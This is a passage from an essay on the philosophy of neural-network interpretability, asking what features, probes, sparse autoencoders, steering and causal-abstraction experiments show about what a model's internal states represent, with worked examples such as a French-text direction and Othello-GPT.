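Some would deny that this is selection. Cappelen and Dever point out that AI systems do not have offspring, mutate at random or risk being eaten before they reproduce. Gradient descent also adjusts a single network, and it works by calculating what a small change would do, whereas natural selection depends on what variants actually did. These differences matter if content requires evolution specifically. They seem less important on Shea's account, since the connection is there because of its effect on the network's performance, as his account requires. Each feature still needs its own argument, because a direction in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary might be a by-product of training that never improved a prediction.

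Another question is whose purposes count. Cappelen and Dever list three options for an AI system: the purposes its designers had in mind, whatever promotes the system's own equivalent of survival, and the goals of the people and the system taken together. They leave the choice open but recommend whichever option would give us, the interpreters, the most knowledge. Designers' intentions may settle what a credit-scoring program is for, but they are less useful for v, which no designer planned.

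Wu objects that all these theories explain what a state represents once a system is using it in the right way, but not how any physical system first came to have representations, which Wu calls *representation genesis*. Wu agrees that natural selection presupposes no representation. But teleosemantics applies only where something downstream already uses a state to guide behaviour, and Wu thinks a system organized like that already represents. Wu finds the same difficulty in the learning period in Dretske's account, because a system must be suitably organized before it can learn to rely on an indicator.

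The calculation above suggests a reply. When k was 0, the later neuron had no effect on the guess, so the network was not using v. Training gradually created that use, and we can describe each step in terms of activations, words and loss. Wu would answer that we have described a physical process without explaining why its result is a representation. A teleosemanticist can say that such a history makes it one. Wu may reject that theory of content, but the theory does not seem to assume any representation at the start.

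Wu also sets a stricter standard, on which a failure must count as a failure within the system's own organization and not only for an observer. In the example, the loss reflects the mistake about Spanish, but the loss belongs to the training procedure. Once training ends, no part of the network registers the mistake, so v would not meet this standard. Wu contrasts representations that meet the standard with *statistical encodings*, which compress regularities in data. Only as an illustration, Wu cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models did worse on problems whose content departed from common associations, though the logic was unchanged. These studies are a poor guide to current models, and Wu does not claim that language models lack representations.

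### Text or the world

French text is an easy case for a language model because it trains on text. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, recounts that when the researchers pushed the activations far enough along this direction, Claude talked only about the bridge and even claimed to be the bridge. Claude's only connection to the bridge was through text, so the direction might be about the bridge or only about the way people write about it.

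Training to predict text seems to favour the second answer. If the bridge were a hoax and people had written exactly the same texts, gradient descent would have produced the same weights. But people wrote many of those texts because of the bridge, so the texts carry information about its colour and length. Developers also usually train a model further after the prediction stage, and may reward it for correct answers. A connection can then persist because the answers it produced were true of the bridge, which is a reason, on a function-based theory, to count the state as being about the bridge. Models that also train on photographs have a more direct link to it.

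A state's content could therefore change during training. Baker and colleagues describe a brain region that may be a precedent. It may have evolved to represent faces and objects, and people who can read now use it for written words.

Alternatively, relations among words may be enough to make an activation be about something. Holists about meaning hold that an expression means what it does partly because of its relations to other expressions. Jumbly Grindrod, a philosopher at the University of Reading, argues that language models embody a view of this kind, though he doesn't claim it is true of human language. The models place words with similar meanings close together. On this view, a word's meaning depends on which words are its neighbours, so a word can have the same meaning in two models whose spaces have different numbers of dimensions if it has the same neighbours in both.

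Sparse autoencoders seem to offer a rival account, in which the word "king" might get its meaning from a sum of features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, independently of its neighbours. Grindrod first replies that parts which can reconstruct an activation need not be parts of a meaning. If we printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, we could reuse many columns to rebuild different words, but we would learn nothing from them about what the words mean.

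Grindrod then looks at real features. For the word "growing" in the opening of *Moby-Dick*, one small model had four noticeably active features. The most active was for "grow" and "grown", and the others were for words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs to do with the body. Most of the meaning of "growing" was in the feature for "grow", so the features hardly broke that meaning down. Larger dictionaries are no closer to a set of basic meanings. Some have millions of features, far more than there are words, and the pressure to keep few features active can produce oddities such as a feature for women's names except "Lily". Grindrod concludes that features belong in the same network of similarities as words. He adds that this works only if the features are countable, since there are infinitely many directions between any two directions but presumably no meaning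 halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning*.

On the holist view, v gets its content from its neighbours, which might include directions for Spanish or for France. That could distinguish "French text" from "accented text" if directions with those two contents would have different neighbours. But v has the same neighbours whether the sentence is French or Spanish, so holism alone gives no reason to call v's response to either one an error.

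### Environment and society

Cappelen and Dever think that researchers won't find content by looking inside a network. They argue that content is like the value of a banknote, which depends on how people use the note, so we couldn't discover it by examining the note's atoms, molecules or threads. Their view is a form of *externalism*, on which what a state is about depends partly on things outside the system, such as its history, its surroundings and other speakers.

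They borrow one version from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Parents name a baby, friends pick up the name, and it spreads from person to person. Someone at the far end of the chain who has only overheard the name "Feynman" can still refer to Feynman, even with mostly false beliefs about him. Similarly, a model that has learned the name "Golden Gate Bridge" from people's texts might refer to the bridge by it, as we refer to places we have never seen.

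Cappelen and Dever's main example is SmartCredit, a hypothetical program that rates loan applicants. Its programmers start with a general-purpose network and train it on millions of old cases, comparing its outputs with the scores that human assessors gave. With other data, the same program might have learned to rate political affiliation. Cappelen and Dever suggest that its outputs are about credit risk because its training linked it to people who were already rating credit risk.

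The account would suit a network that people had trained to sort texts by language, using examples they had labelled French. Its output would be about French even if the network relied on accents, and classifying the Spanish sentence as French would be an error. The account fits v less well, because no one introduced v as a sign for French, and the researcher labelled it only after training. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that internal states are a more complex case than outputs, and they concentrate on outputs.

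They also consider treating a stop-sign detector only as a source of evidence, like a thermometer, without supposing that its output means anything. They object that the detector really responds to some complicated property of images, S, that was correlated with stop signs in the training photographs. A few pieces of coloured tape can make one appear without the other, so we can't assume that the detector is reliable evidence of stop signs. And we can call its response to the tape a misclassification only if we have already decided that its output is about stop signs. The direction v may likewise respond to some mixture of accents, endings and short words that we have no name for.

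Cappelen and Dever are right that a complete description of a network's computation can leave its content open, as it did for the byte that could mean 65 or A. They also conclude that content can only be found outside the network, although they allow elsewhere that internal states help determine it. That conclusion can't be right about features, because two directions in the same network have the same designers, training data and users. If one is about French and the other is about legal contracts, the difference must lie partly in what each responds to and what the network does with it.

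### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues don't try to decide which theory of content is correct. They distinguish three concepts of representation that scientists already use, and ask what each can explain. (Baker and colleagues call them Levels 1 to 3, but do not think that a higher number is better.)

*Representation as information* requires only that a state depend statistically on something. In this sense, the value along v represents French text, accents, and the presence of either, just as a person's heart rate represents excitement. Researchers can use this concept to compare how networks encode their inputs without first arguing about whether the encodings "really" represent anything. But it can't explain mistakes. For example, people who put on prism glasses that reverse the image reach to the wrong side for an object, although their visual systems carry as much information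 about its position as before.

*Representation as usable* requires the information to be relevant to a goal and in a form that later processing could use. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but a simple linear decoder can't extract it until the brain has processed the signals further. Probes test for this kind of accessibility and can show how a network might perform a task.

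This concept also makes room for error. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose a brain area responded to outlets exactly as it does to faces. If we considered only the information it carries, its activity would represent "face or outlet". If we assume that its task is to recognize other people, the response to an outlet is a mistake. Similarly, v's response to the Spanish sentence is a mistake if its task is to help predict French, but a success if its task is to detect text that isn't English. But the researcher chooses the task, which is one reason some philosophers regard content ascriptions as only a gloss on the mechanism. A state can also be usable without affecting what the system does.

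*Representation as used* requires that a state actually have an effect. Neuroscientists say that the monkey brain region MT represents motion partly because altering its activity changes the monkey's judgements about which way a field of dots is moving. With this concept we can explain an error by finding the state that caused it, and we can recognize misuse, where a state carries the right information but a later process responds to it wrongly. But the concept excludes states that will matter only after further learning, such as the memory of a foreign phrase that someone has learned by sound but doesn't yet understand. It may also leave a state's content unsettled, as in the dispute about the frog, which continues even though researchers have known for decades which brain region helps to control the snap.

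At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which concept of representation they used in their thinking and which they used in their publications. Some thought in terms of use but published on usability, and others thought in terms of usability but published on information. No one reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but the pattern makes sense in neuroscience, where it is hard to change one brain state without changing others. Interpretability researchers can change any activation, so they can find out whether a network uses v. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed tests for language models that cover misrepresentation as well as use.

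## What experiments on features show

Researchers have several experimental methods for testing whether a network uses v, but the results often support a weaker claim than the feature's label suggests.

### Probes and recoverable information

A probe measures how well someone can recover a property from a network's activations. Suppose half of a set of test sentences are French. Before we look at the activations, our uncertainty about whether a given sentence is French is 1 bit. If the probe always assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right answer, its average loss is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. The activations therefore carry at least 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 bits of information about whether a sentence is French. They may carry more, since a better probe could have a lower loss.

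It takes very little to carry information in this sense. *Conditional probing* (2021) points out that if we gave every sentence its own number, those numbers would carry as much information about any property of the sentences as a language model's activations do. But nobody could use the numbers to tell French from English without a list of which number goes with which sentence. Researchers therefore often restrict probes to simple calculations such as a weighted sum. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to giving the clues of a scavenger hunt to a child. If the child can follow them, an adult surely can, and if a simple probe can extract the language of a text, the network's later layers could too. A probe's failure is much weaker evidence about what the later layers can do.

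A network's later layers may not use information they could extract from earlier ones. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models on tasks in which a chosen linguistic property could not help, and probes still recovered the property from the activations.

A successful probe thus supports a claim at the physical level, namely that French text and other text produce different patterns of activation values, which a simple calculation can separate.

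### Labels for sparse autoencoders

Researchers can check the label on a sparse autoencoder's feature by asking a language model to predict from the label where the feature will be active in new texts. This test again measures a correlation between activations and text, and three studies from 2025 suggest that it is weak evidence about what a network has learned.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The automatic labels scored about as well on the random copies as on the trained models. A random network still turns different tokens into different activations, so it can easily have a direction that is active on "est" and little else. But nothing in a random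 network is there because it was useful, so on theories of content that appeal to a history of learning, its states are about nothing, even though they get good labels.

In the second study, Paulo and Belrose tested whether repeating the procedure produces the same features. They trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features from one run had a counterpart in the other.

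Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether a large enough dictionary of features would list a network's basic units. When they moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, some of them improved its reconstructions, so the smaller one had been incomplete. They also trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary and found that many of these directions split into others, so they were not basic units. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

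There are reasonable replies to all three. Heap and colleagues noticed that features of the trained models tended to be more abstract than those of the random copies, which were mostly tied to single tokens, so a measure of abstractness might distinguish the two. Paulo and Belrose found that an older type of autoencoder was more stable, and they recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as the list of features the model uses. Song, Muhamed and colleagues argued later in 2025 that researchers could make dictionaries much more consistent by choosing the right design, and reported an average correlation of 0.80 between matched features from different runs. The finding that the Einstein feature can be split into parts is not a problem for someone who never expected a single correct decomposition.

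A 2026 follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by Korznikov and colleagues, is harder to answer. They built artificial data from known features. The autoencoders reproduced 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 9 per cent of the features. On real activations, autoencoders with partly random, frozen components got labels almost as good as those from fully trained autoencoders.

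These findings mean that a researcher who has a direction and a fitting label has identified only a pattern in the activations, and has to intervene to find out whether the network responds to it. They don't show that any particular feature is spurious.

### Harding's three criteria

Suppose that the language model BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. Jacqueline Harding uses this invented case to ask how anyone could test such an explanation. It attributes a mistake to a state inside BERT, so a correlation is not enough to confirm it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

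- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

Philosophers of cognitive science already accept something like these criteria, and Shea's theory includes versions of them. Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition. Her main contribution is to turn each one into an experiment.

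A system has information about a property if a probe can predict that property on inputs the probe was not trained on. Testing whether the system uses the information requires an *ablation*, an intervention that removes or reduces something in the network. The ablation has to make probes less certain about the property while leaving their predictions about other properties roughly unchanged. If the system's output then gets worse "in an expected way", the system was using the information. For example, a model continuing "The man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If the ablation changes this to 50 per cent each, the model was probably using information about whether the subject is singular. If the model instead gives "was" 99 times the probability of "were", its prediction may be worse, but it still has that information.

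Nobody knows in advance how the later layers use an activation, and a probe is only a stand-in for those layers. Harding therefore requires the intervention to work for every plausible probe. In practice, this means training several probes and testing the intervention with each.

When researchers held the French neuron's output at zero, the damage was mostly to predictions on French, so the experiment passes part of this test. It supports the symbolic-level claim that the computation is sensitive to this state. But the result would be much the same if the neuron carried information about something that French text usually has, such as accents. And when an ablation does no damage, the state may still have been in use. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike on the same evening, either of which would have been enough. In the larger model, where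 losing the French neuron hardly mattered, other neurons may have performed the same function.

To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter moves an activation towards the right answer. In the waltzes example, the experimenter changes the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun, while keeping their outputs for other properties the same. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation had misrepresented the word.

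We can do the same with the accented Spanish sentence, whose value along v was 1.8. If we reduce that value to 0, the later neuron stops raising the scores of French words and the prediction improves. So by Harding's test, the activation misrepresented the sentence as French. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same criteria to a small network that compares pairs of things. One of the network's states tracks whether two faces have the same expression, and the paper argues that this state can misrepresent two inputs as the same, which may explain a wrong output.

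Of these tests, this one comes closest to the semantic level, because its result is that a particular activation was wrong about a particular input. But the experimenter has to choose the property before running the test. If we had chosen "accented text" instead of "French", the activation for the Spanish sentence would have been right. The claim that it was an error is therefore only as well supported as our reasons for choosing "French", which have to come from the controls in the test for use.

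### Erasing French without erasing accents

Harding criticizes *iterative null space projection*, a popular method of erasure, because of these controls. In this method, a researcher trains a linear probe for a property, removes from every activation the part that the probe relies on, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats this until no linear probe succeeds.

Suppose the probe for French uses the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a probe for accents uses w = (0.8, 0.6, 0). The two directions are similar, as one would expect if French text usually has accents. For h = (2, 1, 0), the value along v is 2.0 and the value along w is 2.2. Removing French leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0), as before. The value along w is now 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28, so removing French also removed nearly nine-tenths of the signal for accents. If the model gets worse at predicting French words, we can't tell whether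 the loss of French or the confounding loss of accents was responsible.

Harding shows that this happens whenever the two probes rely on overlapping parts of the activation, and that some overlap is inevitable once there are more properties than dimensions. The method also removes everything a linear probe can find, while her test only needs probes to become less certain. The method's inventors found that the removal is still incomplete, since a non-linear probe could recover the property afterwards. Even so, Harding thinks the method gives rough evidence about use.

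In the example, we can do better by moving h only in the direction (0.6, −0.8, 0), which doesn't affect the value along w. To bring the value along v down to 0, we have to move h to (6.29, −4.71, 0). That activation is about three and a half times as long as h and may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive, so we could learn little from a bad output. But a smaller step to (3.07, −0.43, 0) lowers the value along v from 2.0 to 1.5 and keeps the value along w at 2.2. If the scores of French words fall after this step, accents can't explain the drop.

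Harding suggests a general version of this, in which an optimizer gradually changes the activation and is penalized whenever the probes for other properties change their predictions. Researchers can also look for texts that have one property without the other, such as French without accents. Still, they can only control for properties they have thought of. If two properties are so closely tied in the training data that no intervention can separate them, Harding is prepared to say that it is indeterminate which one the activations represent.

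### Patching and steering

In patching, the researcher replaces an activation with one from a different input. In the French example, replacing (2, 1, 0) with (0, 2.5, 0) would leave the later neuron's output unchanged. Patching tests a claim at the symbolic level directly, because it shows which activations have the same effect on a later part of the network.

Patching is less useful for deciding what the interchangeable states have in common. It works best with pairs of inputs that differ in one property, such as two sentences identical except for "he" and "she", but a French sentence and its English translation differ in vocabulary, accents and much else. Harding adds that patching relies on the borrowed activation being correct. If we try to fix BERT's mistake about "waltzes" with an activation from a sentence where it made the same mistake, nothing will change, and we might wrongly conclude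 that the mistake didn't matter. To diagnose a misrepresentation, we need to know what would have happened if the state had been right, but patching only shows the effect of using the state from another input.

Steering adds a direction to an activation, or holds a feature at a chosen value, while the model generates text. Anthropic's researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet by holding its Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its original value. When they raised a feature for brain sciences, Claude's answer to which science is most interesting changed from physics to neuroscience. Yetman thinks features like these are probably representations.

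These experiments show that the features affect what Claude writes, and that the effects fit the labels. They are weaker evidence about what the features do in ordinary use, because a feature set to ten times its original value may have effects that it never has otherwise. The effects are also on output, so a feature that makes a model write about brains could mean "this text is about brains" or "write about brains next". The second is more like an instruction than a description that could be false of the text.

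A failure to steer is hard to interpret too. According to *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), these methods commonly assume that the model represents a concept as one linear direction, in a single layer, and in the same way in every context. If any of these assumptions is false for French, adding v may have little effect even if the model represents French well.

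### Yetman's objection to tasks

Harding holds that activations represent a property relative to a task, which she defines as a set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are. Yetman objects that this makes representations explain too little. A map of Toronto helps to explain how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how they get between any other two points in the city. If the map represented Toronto only for the purpose of the first trip, we would need a new explanation for each of the others.

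Yetman's own account therefore doesn't mention tasks. Yetman holds that a state represents a feature (here, whatever the state stands for) if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances. Yetman takes these conditions to be jointly sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary.

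The list has no criterion of misrepresentation. Harding wants misrepresentation to explain why systems fail, as correct representation explains why they succeed. Yetman replies that a system can fail with an accurate representation and succeed with a partly inaccurate one. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do well by staying on them.

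The objection to tasks seems right that a feature claim should apply to more than one task. If v represents French text, v ought to help explain how the model translates, identifies languages and answers questions in French, and a researcher who has tested it only on next-word prediction should say so. Harding has a practical reason for mentioning the task, since every experiment uses a particular set of inputs. Yetman can't entirely avoid mentioning tasks either, and concedes that how robust a behaviour is depends on the task and the environment.

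The objection to Harding's misrepresentation requirement is less convincing. Harding requires only that an activation could be wrong, and says herself that errors do not always make the output worse. Yetman's second driver supports her, because a map can be wrong about the side streets only if it represents them. Yetman's four conditions identify which states function as representations but not what those states represent, a question on which Yetman expressly stays neutral.

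### Black or white, mine or yours

Two teams that studied the same network faced this question of what its states represent. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and turn over any line of the opponent's discs that they trap. The transcripts listed only moves, such as "E3", and did not include the board or the rules. The model learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01 per cent. The error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the team excluded from training every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, then tested the model on games with all four openings, so it had not simply memorized games.

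The team then trained probes to predict, for each square, whether it was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. Non-linear probes had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent on a network with random weights. The team concluded that the model had a representation of the board, but not a simple linear one.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained network but labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was, and "yours" otherwise. Linear probes for these labels were right 99.6 per cent of the time at the best layer. In the same comparison, linear probes for black and white reached 75.0 per cent and non-linear ones 98.7 per cent. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports similar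 accuracies, and calls the new labels more natural because the rules for legal moves depend only on whose disc is whose.

A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let t be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's, and let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

m = c × t, and therefore c = m × t.

If the network stores m and t along separate directions, a linear probe can read off m directly. It can't recover c, because no weighted sum of m and t equals their product, but a non-linear probe can recover c by multiplying them. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one set of labels into the other, so both sets describe the same board. Both probes therefore gave correct results about what information the network holds, but those results imply different ways of storing it.

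The interventions alone don't settle the matter either. Li and colleagues changed the activations until their probe classified one disc as a different colour, then checked whether the model predicted the legal moves for the altered board. It mostly did, even for boards that could never arise in a real game. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector for "mine" or "yours". Without intervention, the model's predictions averaged 2.72 errors when scored against the altered board. Li and colleagues' method reduced this to 0.12, and Nanda and colleagues' to 0.10. The results are so close because turning over a disc changes both its colour and whether it is "mine" or "yours".

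The second team's labels are favoured by the fact that one vector works for both players. Adding the "mine" vector for a square makes the model treat the disc there as black on Black's turn and as white on White's. The team also found attention heads that attend only to every other move, and so only to one player's moves. These findings are good evidence about which states the computation treats as the same type, and are therefore evidence at the symbolic level. A non-linear probe's success with black and white doesn't count against this evidence.

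This doesn't completely settle what the state represents. "Mine" is a loose name, since the network predicts both players' moves and has no side. And a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is exactly when that player was the last to place it or turn it over. (The four starting discs are an exception until someone turns them over.) So the state could represent the current board or the history of moves. The two match in every legal game, so no probe trained on such games could separate them.

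The network does not always need a representation of the whole board to find legal moves. Towards the end of a game, it often computes them in an earlier layer than the one where probes can recover the whole board. Most empty squares are legal moves by then, so a simpler method may be enough. But altering the represented board state still changed the predictions in these late positions, with an average of only 0.112 errors. The network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves, and Harding would add that what it uses may depend on which positions we count as part of the task.

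### Moving a state from one model to another

In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (August 2026), Cárdenas Piepereit claims to separate vehicle and content more directly. Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to convert one language model's activations into another's, then tested it on 20 questions it had not trained on. For three pairs of models, the network's output was closest to the second model's own activation for the same question 45 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance.

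In the main test, the second model received only the prompt "Answer:", and the experimenter replaced one of its activations with the converted activation for a question that only the first model had read. The second model then wrote up to 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if an activation computed from this text was closer to the one for the original question than to those for the other 19. With the small model Qwen2-0.5B as the first model and Phi-3-mini as the second, 23.3 per cent of trials succeeded, compared with none when the inserted activation was for a wrong question (p = 0.047 after correction for multiple tests). The two other pairs, both with Mistral-7B as the second model, showed no effect.

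The evidence is thin. The positive result is 7 successes in 30 trials, which were three attempts at each of 10 questions and so were not fully independent. The paper has a single author, who reports that AI agents wrote and ran the code, did the statistics and drafted the text.

Cárdenas Piepereit describes the result as the transfer of a representational vehicle, not of content, and reports having set this limit before running the main test. Even in successful trials, the receiving model usually didn't write a correct answer. Given the converted activation for "What is the square of 9?", for instance, it wrote about the area of a triangle. The paper is right not to claim that the second model understood the question. But "vehicle" seems the wrong word for what moved, because the vehicle is the internal state, and the conversion replaced that state with a different list of numbers suited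 to a different model. If the effect is real, some information about the topic of the question survived the conversion. The result therefore supports a claim about information and its effects, but leaves open whether the state was about anything in either model.

### Noticing an injected state

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model can report what its internal states are about. He recorded the activations for a concept, such as "bread", added that pattern to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Adding the pattern could by itself make a model say "bread", so he counted an answer as correct only if the model reported detecting something before it had mentioned the concept. At the best layer and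 strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials, and it almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

An answer like this has two parts: that something is there, and what it is. In *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with large open-weight models. The models could often detect that something had happened to their activations without being able to identify the concept. When they guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete things such as an apple. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models have some direct access to their internal states, but not to their content.

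A computer can do something similar with the byte 01000001. Many memory systems store an extra bit that records whether the number of 1s is odd or even. If a fault changes one digit, the system detects the error whether the byte stands for 65 or for A. A model that detects an injected state in the same way is responding to a type of state, "unusual activation", that belongs to the symbolic level.

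Correct answers about the concept need a further explanation, but that explanation may not require knowledge of content. The injected pattern makes words connected with bread more likely, as steering does, so a model that has detected an anomaly and has to guess the concept will tend to guess "bread". If adding v to a model's activations led it to report a thought about French, the model might have had access to what v is about, or v might have raised the scores of words like "French". To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could look for a direction that is active on French text but does not make the word "French" more likely, and test whether the model can still name the concept.

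## What a circuit description claims

The experiments on v and on injected concepts test one state at a time. A researcher who describes a circuit identifies a set of connected parts and also claims to know how their states produce one another. For example, the claim might be that one component counts French words and a later neuron uses the count to raise the scores of French words. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field by this further aim of translating a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand.

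An algorithm has intermediate variables, such as a count, and operations that compute each variable from earlier ones. To claim that a network carries out the algorithm, a researcher also needs a mapping from activations to the values of each variable. Most disputes about circuits concern this mapping.

### Replacing a partial sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher thinks it first computes s = a + b and then s + c. Given the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. Every correct method of addition gives 6, so the output is not evidence that the network computes s.

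The researcher therefore picks a part of the network that might hold s, runs the network on a second input, (4, 5, 6), and records the activation of that part. Then the researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) again, but replaces the activation with the recorded one. This is an *interchange intervention*, a kind of patching in which (1, 2, 3) is the base input and (4, 5, 6) is the source. In the algorithm, the same change replaces s = 3 with s = 9, so the output should be

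9 + 3 = 12.

Neither input gives 12 by itself, since their sums are 6 and 15. If the network outputs 12, the state has behaved as s does in the algorithm. But so would some other states:

| What the chosen part holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 16 |
| b + c | 12 | 17 |
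| a + b + c | 15 | 20 |

Each number in the first source is 3 higher than in the base, so replacing any two of them raises the total by 6. With the second source, replacing each of the three partial sums gives a different total. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

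If the network does not output 12, the researcher was wrong about this part of the network, but the network may still compute a + b somewhere else. An output of 15 would suggest that the part already holds the complete sum. An output of 9 could mean that the part holds only a, or that the network keeps two copies of s and averages them, because changing one copy from 3 to 9 makes the average 6.

*Causal abstraction* is the general relation that these tests look for. Let N be the network and A the algorithm. One mapping, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and another, ω, translates interventions. A is a causal abstraction of N if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

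τ(N after i) = A after ω(i).

A circuit description claims that we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and carry it out in the algorithm. This claim is at the symbolic level because the translation, τ, groups together activations that have the same effect on the rest of the network.

Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard give a hand-built example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Two neurons compare the numbers x and y. One computes ReLU(x − y) and the other computes ReLU(y − x). For 3 and 3, both output 0. For 3 and 5 they output 0 and 2, and for 9 and 5 they output 4 and 0. The mapping translates equal outputs as "same" and unequal outputs as "different". In a network trained to make such comparisons, Geiger and others found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's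 variables, but they found a match after rotating the axes of the activation space.

### Content from a causal role

That network's task was *hierarchical equality*. It receives two pairs of things, say two shapes and two faces, and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then compares the two results. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the variable for the second comparison has the content "those two faces have the same expression" because of its causal role. In that role, the variable meets Harding's criteria of information, use and misrepresentation, and a state of the network that plays the same role inherits this content.

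For simplicity, the argument assumes that the inputs and outputs already have content. If a shop uses the adding network with the prices of two books as a and b and the delivery charge as c, s represents the combined price of the books. If a hiker uses it to add up three stages of a walk, s represents the distance to the end of the second stage. Every interchange intervention gives the same result in both cases. The causal role explains how content passes from the inputs to the states in between, but if the inputs were about nothing, s would have the same role and, on this argument, no content. The argument therefore yields content about the world only if something else, such as a history of learning, has given the inputs and outputs that content.

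A language model's inputs are tokens. If we grant that tokens stand for words, the state v could be about French text because of the role it plays. We would need a further argument to show that a state is about the Golden Gate Bridge itself and not just about words that describe it.

Saying that a network has made an error requires another assumption. Suppose that the adding network is always right except when a is 7 and b is 8, where s comes out as 14. We can say that the network computes a + b and gets this case wrong, or that it follows a second algorithm, which computes a + b except for 7 and 8, where it gives 14. The second algorithm fits the network perfectly, and on that description s is never mistaken, so the disjunction problem arises again. Geiger, Harding and Icard recognize that misrepresentation seems to depend on preferring an algorithm that may fit less well. They suggest that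 the simpler algorithm may predict new behaviour better, or that a larger system may treat the odd response as an error and correct it. Those are good reasons for preferring a + b, but we can't derive them from the causal role of s.

### Rocks that run programs

On an early theory, a physical system implements a computation if we can map its states onto the computation's states so that the two sequences match. Hilary Putnam proposed a theory of this kind in 1967, but he and John Searle later argued that it makes implementation trivial. On this theory, a rock that warms in the sun from 10 degrees to 12 and then to 15 would count as adding 1, 2 and 3 if we let 10 degrees stand for the input (1, 2, 3), 12 degrees for the partial sum s = 3 and 15 degrees for the output 6. We can construct a similar mapping for any program and any object that passes through enough different states.

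David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that the mapping must preserve causal structure. On his account, the system must divide into parts that correspond to the components of the computation's state, and these parts must affect one another as the components do. The rock has no part that holds s, and no change we could make to it at 12 degrees would both count as changing s to 9 and lead it to "output" 12. Interchange interventions test whether a network has this kind of causal structure.

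### Mappings that do the adding

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, revived the worry by proving that interventions alone do not remove it. They let the mapping recode each layer's activations in any reversible way, however complicated. Every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves the task, given some fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activation that leads to it. (The others are that the possible inputs are countable and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.)

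As a rough example, suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, without ever computing a + b. Its activations for (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) differ, so we can recode them and label one part of each code s, to stand for a + b. We then put the s from (4, 5, 6) into the code for (1, 2, 3) and turn the mixed code back into an activation. No ordinary input produces the mixed code, so we can choose which activation it becomes, and we choose one from which the network outputs 12, the sum of 9 (4 + 5) and 3. If we do this for every pair of inputs, the network passes every test for computing a + b, even though we did the additions, such as 9 + 3, ourselves when we built the mapping.

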